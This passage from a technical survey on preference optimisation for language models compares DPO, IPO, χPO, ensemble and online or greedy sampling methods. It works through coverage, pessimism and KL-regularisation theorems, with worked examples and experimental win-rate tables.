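| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

The reduction in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between runs. In a separate run of five passes over the data, HyPO again stayed closer to π_ref than DPO did. The evidence for better summaries is weaker at 1.4 billion parameters, where the gain of about four points is less than twice the standard deviation of either method. HyPO also took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO.

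HyPO also did better than DPO in a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. HyPO also penalised response length in this experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference.

HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below published results for PPO, which suggests that regularisation is only part of what DPO lacks. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues support this. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR with DPO's loss and changed only the data. For the online version, they drew 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The online version won more often than the offline version, with the same regulariser and number of gradient steps. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference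 Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that DPO on fresh samples, labelled by a model fitted to the offline pairs, consistently beats offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which makes a good reward model easier to learn than a good policy from the same comparisons. In their best-of-N tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy.

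### When DPO extrapolates correctly

Comparisons of A with B can be informative about C if the policy computes its probabilities from features that the responses share. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that π_ref gives equally often:

| Response | Features | Reward | In the dataset? | Probability after DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | yes | 1.1% |
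| y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | no | 98.9% |

The reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights 1 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights in the opposite order, which would make y₃ the worst response, but their argument works with the order used here.) With enough comparisons, DPO learns that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5. The features change by the same amount from y₂ to y₃ as from y₁ to y₂, so the implied reward rises by another 4.5. DPO therefore identifies y₃ as the best response without any comparison that includes it.

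This extrapolation can also fail. Suppose the second feature measures detail, and y₃ is so detailed that it is unreadable and has a reward of 0. The comparisons between y₁ and y₂ are unchanged, so the DPO-trained policy still produces y₃ 98.9% of the time. DPO extrapolates correctly only if the dataset covers the relevant direction in feature space and the reward depends on the features in the same way outside the dataset.

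This may explain why DPO training can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. The lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset, as it does in the table, where even the preferred response y₂ falls from 33% to 1.1%. Whether this is desirable depends on which responses gain probability.

Song and colleagues reproduced both outcomes in simulations. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 training pairs covered 50 responses but not the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a trained reward model raised the probability of the best response, while the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely. In the second, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, although the data contained no information about their quality.

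Real networks fall somewhere between these cases, and several comparisons suggest that DPO's implicit rewards extrapolate less well than a separate reward model's. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports this consistently for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, find that the gap can arise even when both use the same data, loss and language model. An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the response, while DPO's score depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens. Razin and colleagues find that implicit reward models often do worse when the tokens differ from those in training. Swamy and colleagues found that implicit rewards were less accurate even on held-out pairs from the training distribution,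 so unfamiliar responses do not explain the whole difference.

### How the curvature of the loss matters

Even for responses in the dataset, the loss function affects how accurately training recovers their reward gaps. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse this for a family of offline methods that includes DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss. With z for the winner's log-ratio to π_ref minus the loser's, the two losses in their experiments are

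DPO: log(1 + exp(−βz))

IPO: (βz − 1)²

For a pair with a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as z grows, so training can always reduce it by pushing the two responses further apart. The IPO loss is lowest at z = 1/β and rises beyond that.

Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. As a function of the gap βz, the IPO loss has a constant curvature of 2. The DPO loss has a curvature of σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), which falls from 0.197 at βz = 1 to 0.00066 at βz = 7.3. Near the minimum, an error of δ in the gap raises the average loss by about half the curvature times δ². If training stops with the loss 0.0001 above its minimum, the gap can be off by about 0.01 with IPO. With DPO, it can be off by about 0.03 when the gap is 1 and 0.55 when the gap is 7.3.

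The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues combines this effect with coverage. Let ε be the excess loss, c the curvature and C a coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, which never needs to exceed the largest ratio between that policy and the data distribution. If z always lies between −L and L, then on average over prompts

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^L/2) · Cε/c

The proof first uses curvature to turn the excess loss into a mean squared reward error of at most 2ε/c on the data. Coverage then limits the error under π* to C times that amount. Converting reward errors into probabilities introduces the factor e^L. C appears only in the ratio C/c, so the effects of low curvature and poor coverage multiply. Lowering the curvature from 0.197 to 0.00066 therefore increases the terms containing this ratio as much as making the coverage coefficient about 300 times larger.

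This theorem effectively requires global coverage, so it is consistent with the separation by Song and colleagues, even though it appears to need coverage of only one policy. Agarwal and colleagues assume that every log-probability, including those of π_ref, has magnitude at most L/4, so no response can have a probability below e^(−L/4). In the example with A, B and C, L must be at least 55, so e^L is at least about 10^24 and the bound is useless.

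Agarwal and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the trained model's summaries against those of the starting model. Both methods improved at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed close to its peak.

| Measurement at the end of training | DPO | IPO |
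|---|---|---|
| Average size of z | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature with respect to βz | 0.00066 | 2.0 |

Under DPO, the probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both fell sharply. The probabilities of rejected summaries fell faster, so the loss kept improving while the model's summaries got worse. Under IPO, both probabilities fell only mildly. These results fit the theory, though they come from one small model and one task. IPO's squared loss has better curvature, but it matches a model in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the reward gap, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

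IPO's squared loss does not solve the problem of unseen responses either. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, IPO can also return a policy whose objective is minus infinity, even when that policy exactly minimises the expected IPO loss. If the dataset contains only A and B, the IPO loss also depends only on the gap between them, so C can again receive 99% of the probability.

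## When is it enough that the data cover one good policy?

An offline learner forgoes some reward if it scores a good response too low, but if it scores a bad response too high, it may end up producing that response nearly all the time. Data that cover a good policy limit underestimation of the responses that policy produces. But a rarely sampled bad response can still look like the best available because of a wrong extrapolation or a single label that favors it by chance.

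Pessimism guards against overestimation by lowering scores more when they are less certain. Suppose people rate responses from 0 to 1. Response A has 1,000 ratings with an average of 0.70, and response C has two ratings, both 1. C has the higher average, but if the learner subtracts 1/√N from each average, where N is the number of ratings, A scores 0.67 and C scores 0.29.

A short argument shows why coverage of one policy is then enough. Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy, without any KL penalty. Suppose the penalty b(x, y) is at least as large as the error in every estimated reward r̂(x, y). If π̂ maximises the average of r̂ − b, then for any other policy π*

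J(π̂) ≥ E_π̂(r̂ − b) ≥ E_π*(r̂ − b) ≥ J(π*) − 2E_π*(b)

The left-hand inequality holds because r̂ − b never exceeds the true reward, and the middle one because π̂ is the maximiser. The loss relative to π* is therefore at most twice the average penalty under π*. Uncertainty about responses that π* never gives does not affect the bound.

### From logged decisions to preferences

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns to make a sequence of decisions from logged data. Early analyses assumed that the data covered every policy. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) assumes only that the data cover one optimal policy. Its simplest algorithm works backwards from the last decision and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N from the estimated value of each action in each situation, where N is the number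 of times the data contain that action in that situation. The paper's bound weights the uncertainty about each action by the probability that the optimal policy reaches that situation and takes that action, so actions the policy never takes add nothing to the bound.

Preference learning needs a different measure of uncertainty, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward and most possible responses never occur in the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) solved this for policies built from d known features. As Huang and colleagues report in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, their pessimistic algorithm has a guarantee of the form

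J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √(poly(C(π*), d)/n)

for every comparison policy π*. The symbol ≲ hides constant factors, n is the number of labelled pairs, C(π*) is the single-policy coverage coefficient and "poly" stands for some polynomial. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhan and co-authors (2023), allows more general reward functions. Its algorithm considers all the reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough and looks for the policy with the best worst case among them. For a language model, that search is impractical.

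### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues found a way to get pessimism without estimating uncertainty explicitly. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. The reasoning starts from how reward errors carry over from one policy to another. Let e be the error in the estimated reward gap between a response and a random response from π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

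E_π|e| ≤ √C_avg(π) · √(E_ref(e²))

The averaged coverage coefficient C_avg(π) therefore limits how much larger the error can be under π than under π_ref.

The KL penalty doesn't control this factor because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio instead of the ratio itself. In the earlier example of a response whose probability rises from 10^−12 to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.22, but the averaged coverage coefficient is 100 million. The limit on the reward error therefore grows by a factor of 10,000. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C_avg(π) − 1)/2, controls C_avg(π) directly.

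χPO combines the two penalties. Its target policy maximises

E_π(r) − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The chi-squared term supplies the pessimism. The KL term is there for a technical reason. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses probability zero, and one can no longer read their rewards off the policy as DPO does. With both terms, setting the derivative to zero gives

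r(x, y) = β · φ(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

φ(z) = z + log z

DPO uses log z in place of φ(z). The term that depends only on the prompt again cancels between two responses, so the χPO loss for a labelled pair is −log σ(βφ(ratio of winner) − βφ(ratio of loser)). Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ to [−2R_max, 2R_max].

For small ratios, the two functions behave alike. For large ratios, the linear term dominates, and χPO needs a much smaller change in probability to express the same reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and a response starts with a ratio of 1. To raise its implied reward by 1, DPO must multiply its probability by about 22,000, while χPO multiplies it by 8.8. In general, the ratio under χPO's target policy is at most about 1 + R_max/β, compared with exp(R_max/β) under a KL penalty alone.

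The three-response example from the discussion of coverage coefficients shows the effect at β = 0.1.

| Response | Reward | π_ref | Optimum with KL penalty | Optimum with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 2.4% | 60.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 9.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| C | 1 | 0.1% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Averaged coverage | | | 344 | 2.0 |

These are the optima for the true rewards, so the lower probability of C reduces the true expected reward, from 0.78 to 0.20. χPO can recover some of this loss by using a smaller β, because its ratios grow only in proportion to 1/β.

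### The guarantee and its proof

The main theorem assumes that the pairs come from π_ref, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R_max, and that the class of candidate policies Π contains the target policy. It also assumes that the reward gaps implied by any candidate are at most V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies, for every π* at once,

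J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R_max) √(C_avg(π*) L/n) + β C_avg(π*) + V² e^(4R_max) L/(βn)

where L = log(|Π|/δ). With the best β for a given π*, the whole bound reduces to the size of the square-root term. Twice the coverage coefficient then requires twice as many pairs, and half the error requires four times as many. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response wins almost every time, the labels barely distinguish a large reward gap from a very large one.

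In outline, the proof has three steps.

1. Maximum likelihood on the labelled pairs makes the mean squared error of the implied reward gaps small under π_ref. Call it ε².
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality above, the average error under any policy π is at most about ε√C_avg(π).
3. The policy that χPO returns maximises the doubly penalised objective for its own implied reward. As in the earlier proof for DPO and RLHF, this bounds its loss by the reward errors under π* and π̂, but here the chi-squared penalties stay in the bound:

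J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (ε√C_avg(π*) + βC_avg(π*)) + (ε√C_avg(π̂) − βC_avg(π̂))

The last bracket contains the coverage of the learned policy, which could be very poor. But an expression of the form εu − βu² is at most ε²/(4β) for every u. Once the coverage of π̂ is bad enough for the reward error to matter, the penalty outweighs that error. The only coverage left in the bound is that of π*, and choosing β = ε/√C_avg(π*) balances the terms.

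Choosing β this way requires knowing C_avg(π*). If β does not depend on C_avg(π*), the error bound grows in proportion to C_avg(π*) instead of its square root. For a policy with coverage 100, the same guarantee then requires 100 times as many pairs as that choice of β would need.

### Where DPO fails and χPO succeeds

Huang and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the difference is large. The table uses 1,000 pairs and β = 0.05. About 13.5% of such datasets contain neither of the two rare responses. Suppose the learner is told that one of these two is excellent and the other worthless, but not which. A dataset with neither response fits both possibilities equally well, and the table shows results for the case where the learner picks the wrong one.

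| Response | π_ref | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO policy | χPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Expected true reward | | | | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward estimates. χPO still does well because a response that π_ref produces once in 2,000 samples can't gain much probability.

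A larger β would help DPO here. At β = 0.15, its expected reward would be 0.47. But a large β also makes DPO respond weakly to small reward differences that the data do show. When Huang and colleagues add a prompt with such a difference, DPO's loss is at least proportional to 1/log n for every choice of β, with a probability of at least 6%. Halving a loss proportional to 1/log n requires squaring the size of the dataset. χPO's loss falls faster, as 1/√n.

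A popular alternative adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep sampled responses probable, but it also fails on the same construction. Its existing guarantees require the class of rewards or policies to be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition.

### Competing with what the data cover

Neither method finds the rare good response in this example. A policy that always gives that response has a coverage coefficient of 2,000, and no algorithm can identify the response from data in which it never appears. χPO's guarantee is useful because it also applies to the policy that always gives the decent response, whose coefficient is 2.

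More data can therefore change which policy gives the strongest guarantee. In the example with responses A, B and C, always giving B earns 0.5 and has coverage of about 10, while always giving C earns 1 and has coverage of 1,000. Suppose the error bound is 0.1 times the square root of the coverage. The comparison with B then guarantees a reward of at least 0.18, and the comparison with C guarantees nothing. With 100 times as many pairs, the 0.1 in the bound falls to 0.01, and the guarantees become 0.47 from B and 0.68 from C. Since the starting model, π_ref, has coverage 1 against itself, the learned policy is also never much worse than π_ref.

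Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates over three runs with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
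| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods are indistinguishable. χPO holds up better under long training and a small β, as the theory predicts, but it also lost about eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at equal β somewhat favors χPO, because its penalty is stronger for the same β.

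### How much pessimism is worth under a KL penalty

The χPO bound measures plain reward, and its error shrinks as 1/√n. Recent work on the KL-regularised objective finds that error can shrink as 1/n, because the penalty gives the objective curvature around its maximum. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle how many samples this takes, up to logarithmic factors, for numerical rewards and finite sets of S prompts and A responses. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N from each average reward and inserts the result in the formula for π*_β. With C for the single-policy coverage of π*_β, the shortfall in the regularised objective is about

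SAC/(βn) if β is larger than √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) otherwise

They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Suppose SAC is 1,000 and the acceptable shortfall is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the slower rate requires 10 million samples, while the faster rate at β = 0.1 requires 1 million.

A learner can get the 1/n rate without pessimism, but Ji and colleagues note that the known bound for doing so has an extra factor of exp(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1. That bound is for preference labels, unlike theirs. The factor equals the earlier cap on the coverage of π*_β, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 2.7 at β = 1. A strong penalty thus removes much of the need for pessimism, and the case for adding it is clearest when β is small.

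Later papers extend these results. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the faster rate with pessimism when the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π). *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains it without pessimism for problems with several decisions in sequence. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed when β is large.

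### When another model wrote the data

χPO penalises distance from π_ref, which makes sense if π_ref wrote the responses. If another model wrote them, a response can be common under π_ref and still be rare in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that χPO can then fail too. They also object that the four-response example above relies on training to change the scores of responses that never appear in the data, which gradient descent might not do. In their own examples, the misleading response does appear, but rarely.

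One example has three responses, and the best of them makes up more than half of the data. A bad response appears once and wins by chance, which happens in 27% of comparisons when the reward gap is 1. For any β and any dataset size, DPO has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in expected reward. The same is true of χPO if β is at most 1/3. In another example, the starting model is already the best available policy, but its most likely response appears rarely in the data and loses by chance, so training makes the model worse.

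Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method that gives more weight to well-covered responses and gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs until those pairs stop affecting training. Its largest gains over DPO across several settings were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark.

Another approach estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the dataset into equal parts and train a DPO-style model on each. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest any model gives it, apart from a correction that puts the models on a common scale. A response therefore stays unlikely if only one model gives it too high a probability. The guarantee depends on how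 well the actual data cover a single policy, and running the algorithm doesn't require knowing which model wrote the responses.

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many language models, including GPT-4. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, at each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | Ensemble | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
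|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

Plain DPO improved for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while the ensemble levelled off. These results support the method more than its theorem. The proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and the number of models it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For the roughly 10^470 possible responses in the earlier calculation, it requires more than 7,500 models. The experiments used two or three and combined their probabilities token by token, which only approximates the policy in the proof. Using more models made the results worse for two of the starting models, because each model in the ensemble then had less data.

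### Preferences that fit no reward

All these guarantees assume that each response has a reward. Without that assumption, preferences can be intransitive, and there may be no best response. A common substitute for the best policy is the minimax winner, which has the highest possible win rate against its toughest opponent.

Huang and colleagues prove that covering a minimax winner isn't enough to learn one. Their proof uses one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. Responses a, b and c always tie with one another, and the learner knows that their results against d follow one of two patterns.

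| Response | Against d, pattern 1 | Against d, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | ties | always loses |
| b | always loses | ties |
| c | always wins | always loses |

No reward function fits either pattern, because two responses that tie would need equal rewards and would then do equally well against d. Always giving a is a minimax winner under pattern 1, and always giving b is one under pattern 2. If π_ref gives a and b half the time each, both policies have a coverage coefficient of 2. But the data never include d, so the labels have the same distribution under both patterns, however many pairs the learner collects.

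If the learner settles on a and pattern 2 holds, d beats a every time. Choosing b fails in the same way under pattern 1. The best hedge plays b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, but under either pattern some opponent still beats it 62.5% of the time. The theorem measures failure by the duality gap, which here is twice the toughest opponent's margin of wins over losses, so the hedge has a gap of 1/2. The theorem proves that every algorithm has an average gap of at least 1/8 under at least one of the patterns.

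Pessimism can't fix this, because the value of a minimax winner depends on every opponent. When responses have rewards, the value of always giving a depends only on a, so a learner can ignore d and still match the covered policy. Without rewards, a learner that ignores d can't tell whether a is unbeatable or always loses to d. So the data must cover the strong opponents as well as the winner.

They needn't cover every opponent. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of χPO that first learns a preference function from the labelled pairs and then repeatedly improves the policy against its own current responses. For any limit C on the chi-squared divergence from π_ref, its duality gap is at most

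(advantage of the best opponent over the best opponent within the limit) + C · (estimation error)

The estimation error vanishes with more data. The other term is small if, for every strong opponent, there is a well-covered one that does almost as well against the learned policy. This condition is weaker than an older one, unilateral concentrability, which requires the data to cover every pairing of the minimax winner with another policy. Even the weaker condition fails in the example with d. If the learner always gives b and pattern 1 holds, the opponents in the data only tie with it, while d always wins.

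## Does sampling from the current model remove the dependence on the starting model?

Online DPO draws new pairs in every round, so a response missing from the earlier data has more chances to appear. But if the starting model almost never generates a good response, the first policies may not generate one either. When β is small, online DPO can therefore depend on the starting model as heavily as offline training does.

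### A lower bound for online DPO

Xie and colleagues prove this with a single prompt and two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy on which online DPO fails with constant probability. Every policy it produces falls short of the best KL-regularised objective by at least 1/8, for any number of rounds up to

½ · exp(1/(8β))

This is about 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

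In the construction, the good response has reward 1 and the other has reward 1/2. The starting model gives the good response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), about 0.2% at β = 0.02. The learner chooses between only two policies, π_ref and π*_β.

1. The good response rarely comes up. While the current policy is π_ref, both draws are the worse response with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
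2. A pair of identical responses carries no information. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy.
3. The policy does not move. Both candidates fit the data equally well, and the proof resolves the tie in favour of π_ref. The next round then starts from the same position.

Over 1/(2ε) rounds, the chance that no pair contains the good response is about 37%. In that case the policy stays at π_ref throughout, and its objective is just over 1/2. A policy that always gives the good response would have a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, for an objective of 7/8. The actual shortfall is therefore close to 3/8 when ε is small.

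The result depends on the tie-breaking rule, because a learner that preferred the untried policy would reach the optimum immediately. But gradient descent from π_ref behaves as the proof assumes, because the gradient of the DPO loss on two identical responses is zero. Xie and colleagues say the same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for iterative DPO, which draws a large batch from each policy. They also expect reinforcement learning with PPO to fail here, even though it samples from the current policy.

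### Which rare responses are worth finding

The theorem's constants simplify the proof but understate the difficulty. At β = 0.05, the formula covers only six rounds. Suppose instead that the rewards are 1 and 0, and the starting model gives the good response with probability e^−10, about once in 22,000 draws. The optimal regularised policy multiplies the odds of the good response by e^(1/0.05) = e^20, from about e^−10 to e^10, so it gives the good response more than 99.99% of the time. A learner that samples from π_ref still needs about 22,000 draws, or 11,000 pairs, to see the good response once. Until then, its objective is 0.5 below the optimum.

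Foster and colleagues restate the result as a bound on feedback, in their setting of numerical rewards. Up to constant factors, online DPO needs at least

min( C(π*_β), exp(R_max/β) )

feedback queries in the worst case. In the example, the coverage coefficient is about 22,000 and the exponential is 485 million, so the bound is about 22,000.

The exponential term reflects the KL penalty. Always giving a response y incurs a penalty of β log(1/π_ref(y | x)), which is worthwhile only if the gain in reward is larger. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.05, the penalty equals the gain when y has a starting probability of e^−20, or one in 485 million. If the good response had a starting probability of e^−30, the optimal policy would give it only 0.005% of the time, and never finding it would reduce the objective by about 0.000002. The coverage coefficient would still be close to its maximum of 485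 million. The bound describes the hardest problem with a given coefficient, so an easier problem with the same coefficient may need very little feedback.

The bound is also limited to passive sampling. In the construction by Xie and colleagues, coverability is at most 2, so a sampler that tried both responses equally often would find the good one within a few draws.

### Drawing both responses from the current policy

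Good coverage by the starting model doesn't guarantee success either. Xie and colleagues remark that when β is small, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring even if π_ref covers the good responses well.

For example, suppose π_ref gives responses A and B half the time each, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and β = 0.05. The learner's estimate of A's reward minus B's is limited to between −1 and 1. The first pair that contains both responses has a 27% chance of being labelled in favour of B. If it is, the best fit to that single label is a gap of −1, and the resulting policy gives A with probability e^−20, or about two in a billion. Nearly every later pair then consists of two Bs, and it takes about 240 million more pairs, on average, to get another comparison of A with B.

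If the second response comes from π_ref instead, about half of all later pairs compare A with B, whatever the current policy is, and the new labels soon correct the mistake. A large first batch also helps, because a single wrong label then has little influence.

Xie and colleagues analyse an algorithm that draws the second response from π_ref, but in their language model experiments they drew both responses from the current policy. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also favours pairs from two different policies, in its case because DPO then converges faster.

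### Learning about a response without drawing it

The lower bound uses one prompt and two responses with nothing in common, so it leaves out what a language model can learn from other prompts through its shared parameters.

Suppose the good response in the e^−10 example checks its own calculation, and the starting model often does this on other prompts. Comparisons on those prompts can teach the policy that checking adds g to the reward. If the policy applies the same adjustment everywhere, the odds of the good response rise by a factor of e^(g/β), where β is 0.05 in the table.

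| Reward gap inferred from other prompts | Probability of the good response | Average draws to see it once |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.00003% | 3.3 million |
| 0 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.67% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 1 |

When β is small, this kind of transfer has a large effect. Inferring only a quarter of the true gap cuts the wait for the good response from 22,000 draws to about 150. But if checking tends to lose on the other prompts, the good response becomes rarer than it was at the start.

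When transfer promotes a bad response instead, on-policy sampling has an advantage over offline training, because the policy now produces that response and an annotator can compare it with one sampled from π_ref. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, they may be the same bad response, and the mistake can persist.

The lower bound implies that any general guarantee for online DPO must either depend exponentially on 1/β or assume something about the starting model or about transfer between responses. It can't be used to predict how long a real training run will take.

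### Why greedy sampling can have good guarantees

Several recent theorems seem to show that no exploration is needed. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that fits a reward function to all comparisons so far, plugs it into the formula for π*_β, and draws one response from the resulting policy and one from π_ref. The learner adds no bonus for uncertain responses. Its regret is its total shortfall in the KL-regularised objective over T rounds. For Bradley-Terry preferences, they prove that this regret grows only logarithmically in T.

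Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a sharper version. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner considers N candidate reward functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≲ (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ)

The argument is simplest for numerical rewards, where it has three parts.

1. The KL penalty gives the objective curvature, so the shortfall in round t is at most 1/β times a mean squared reward error. The average is over responses from a policy that lies between the current one and the optimum.
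2. Fitting the past data keeps the average squared error under the earlier policies below a constant times log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).
3. Every policy in the argument has the form π_ref · exp(reward/β)/Z. The probabilities that two such policies give to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so the error in part 1 is at most e^(2/β) times the error in part 2.

Summing 1/(t − 1) over all rounds gives the factor log T. The lower bound of Xie and colleagues concerns β rather than T, so the two results are compatible. The example with starting probability e^−10 illustrates this.

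| | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response under π*_β | 0.012% | 99.995% |
| Shortfall of π_ref in one round | 0.00003 | 0.50 |
| Total shortfall over 11,000 rounds | 0.36 | 5,500 |
| Factor e^(2/β) in the greedy bound | 7.4 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

At β = 0.05, the greedy bound is far larger than the regret the learner accumulates while it waits for the good response. At β = 1, the bound is useful, but the penalty is so strong that even the optimal policy hardly ever gives the good response. So although greedy sampling still takes thousands of draws to find it, the delay adds almost no regret on the regularised objective. As Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) caution in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, low regret on that objective need not mean low regret in plain reward.

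Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor. The example suggests that it needs some exponential factor. If the learner resolves ties in favour of π_ref, it loses about 0.5 per round until the good response appears. If that response starts with probability exp(−1/(2β)), which is e^−10 at β = 0.05, it takes about ½ · exp(1/(2β)) rounds to appear.

The exponential factor comes from passive sampling rather than from the KL-regularised problem. With numerical rewards and K possible responses, Ji and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm, which adds a bonus to rarely tried responses, has regret of about (K/β) · log² T. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when β isn't too small. But K counts every response separately, so the bound is useless for a language model with 10^470 possible responses.

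Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches for richer classes of reward functions, where the known bound for optimism depends on the eluder dimension. This dimension roughly counts how many times reward functions that fit all the earlier data can still disagree about a new response. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is better when the eluder dimension exceeds e^(2/β) · log T. For a million rounds, that threshold is about 100 at β = 1 and nearly 7 billion at β = 0.1.

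Their simulation shows the same pattern. It uses three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and runs for 5,000 rounds with numerical rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for the larger values of β, but the optimistic algorithm became the better of the two as β fell towards 0.0005. Wu and colleagues found little difference between greedy and optimistic sampling with preference labels, but they tested only β = 1, with six possible responses.

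*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reports a stronger-sounding result, but it scores the learner differently. The score depends only on the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, not on the probabilities that the policy gives to the others. On this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs, even when both responses are drawn from the current policy. The proof assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that every candidate gives the best response a higher reward than the second-best by at least some fixed margin.

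The fixed limit can be very large. For pairwise comparisons, Kang's bound contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest size of any reward after centring. In the earlier case with A and B, a wrong first label can make the learner prefer the wrong one for 240 million pairs. It eventually recovers, so its total regret is finite, but the expected total is in the tens of millions. Kang also proves a bound for offline learning from π_ref that doesn't have the exponential factor. The proof for the online learner relates its samples back to π_ref, so the online bound doesn't account for any improvement in coverage during training.

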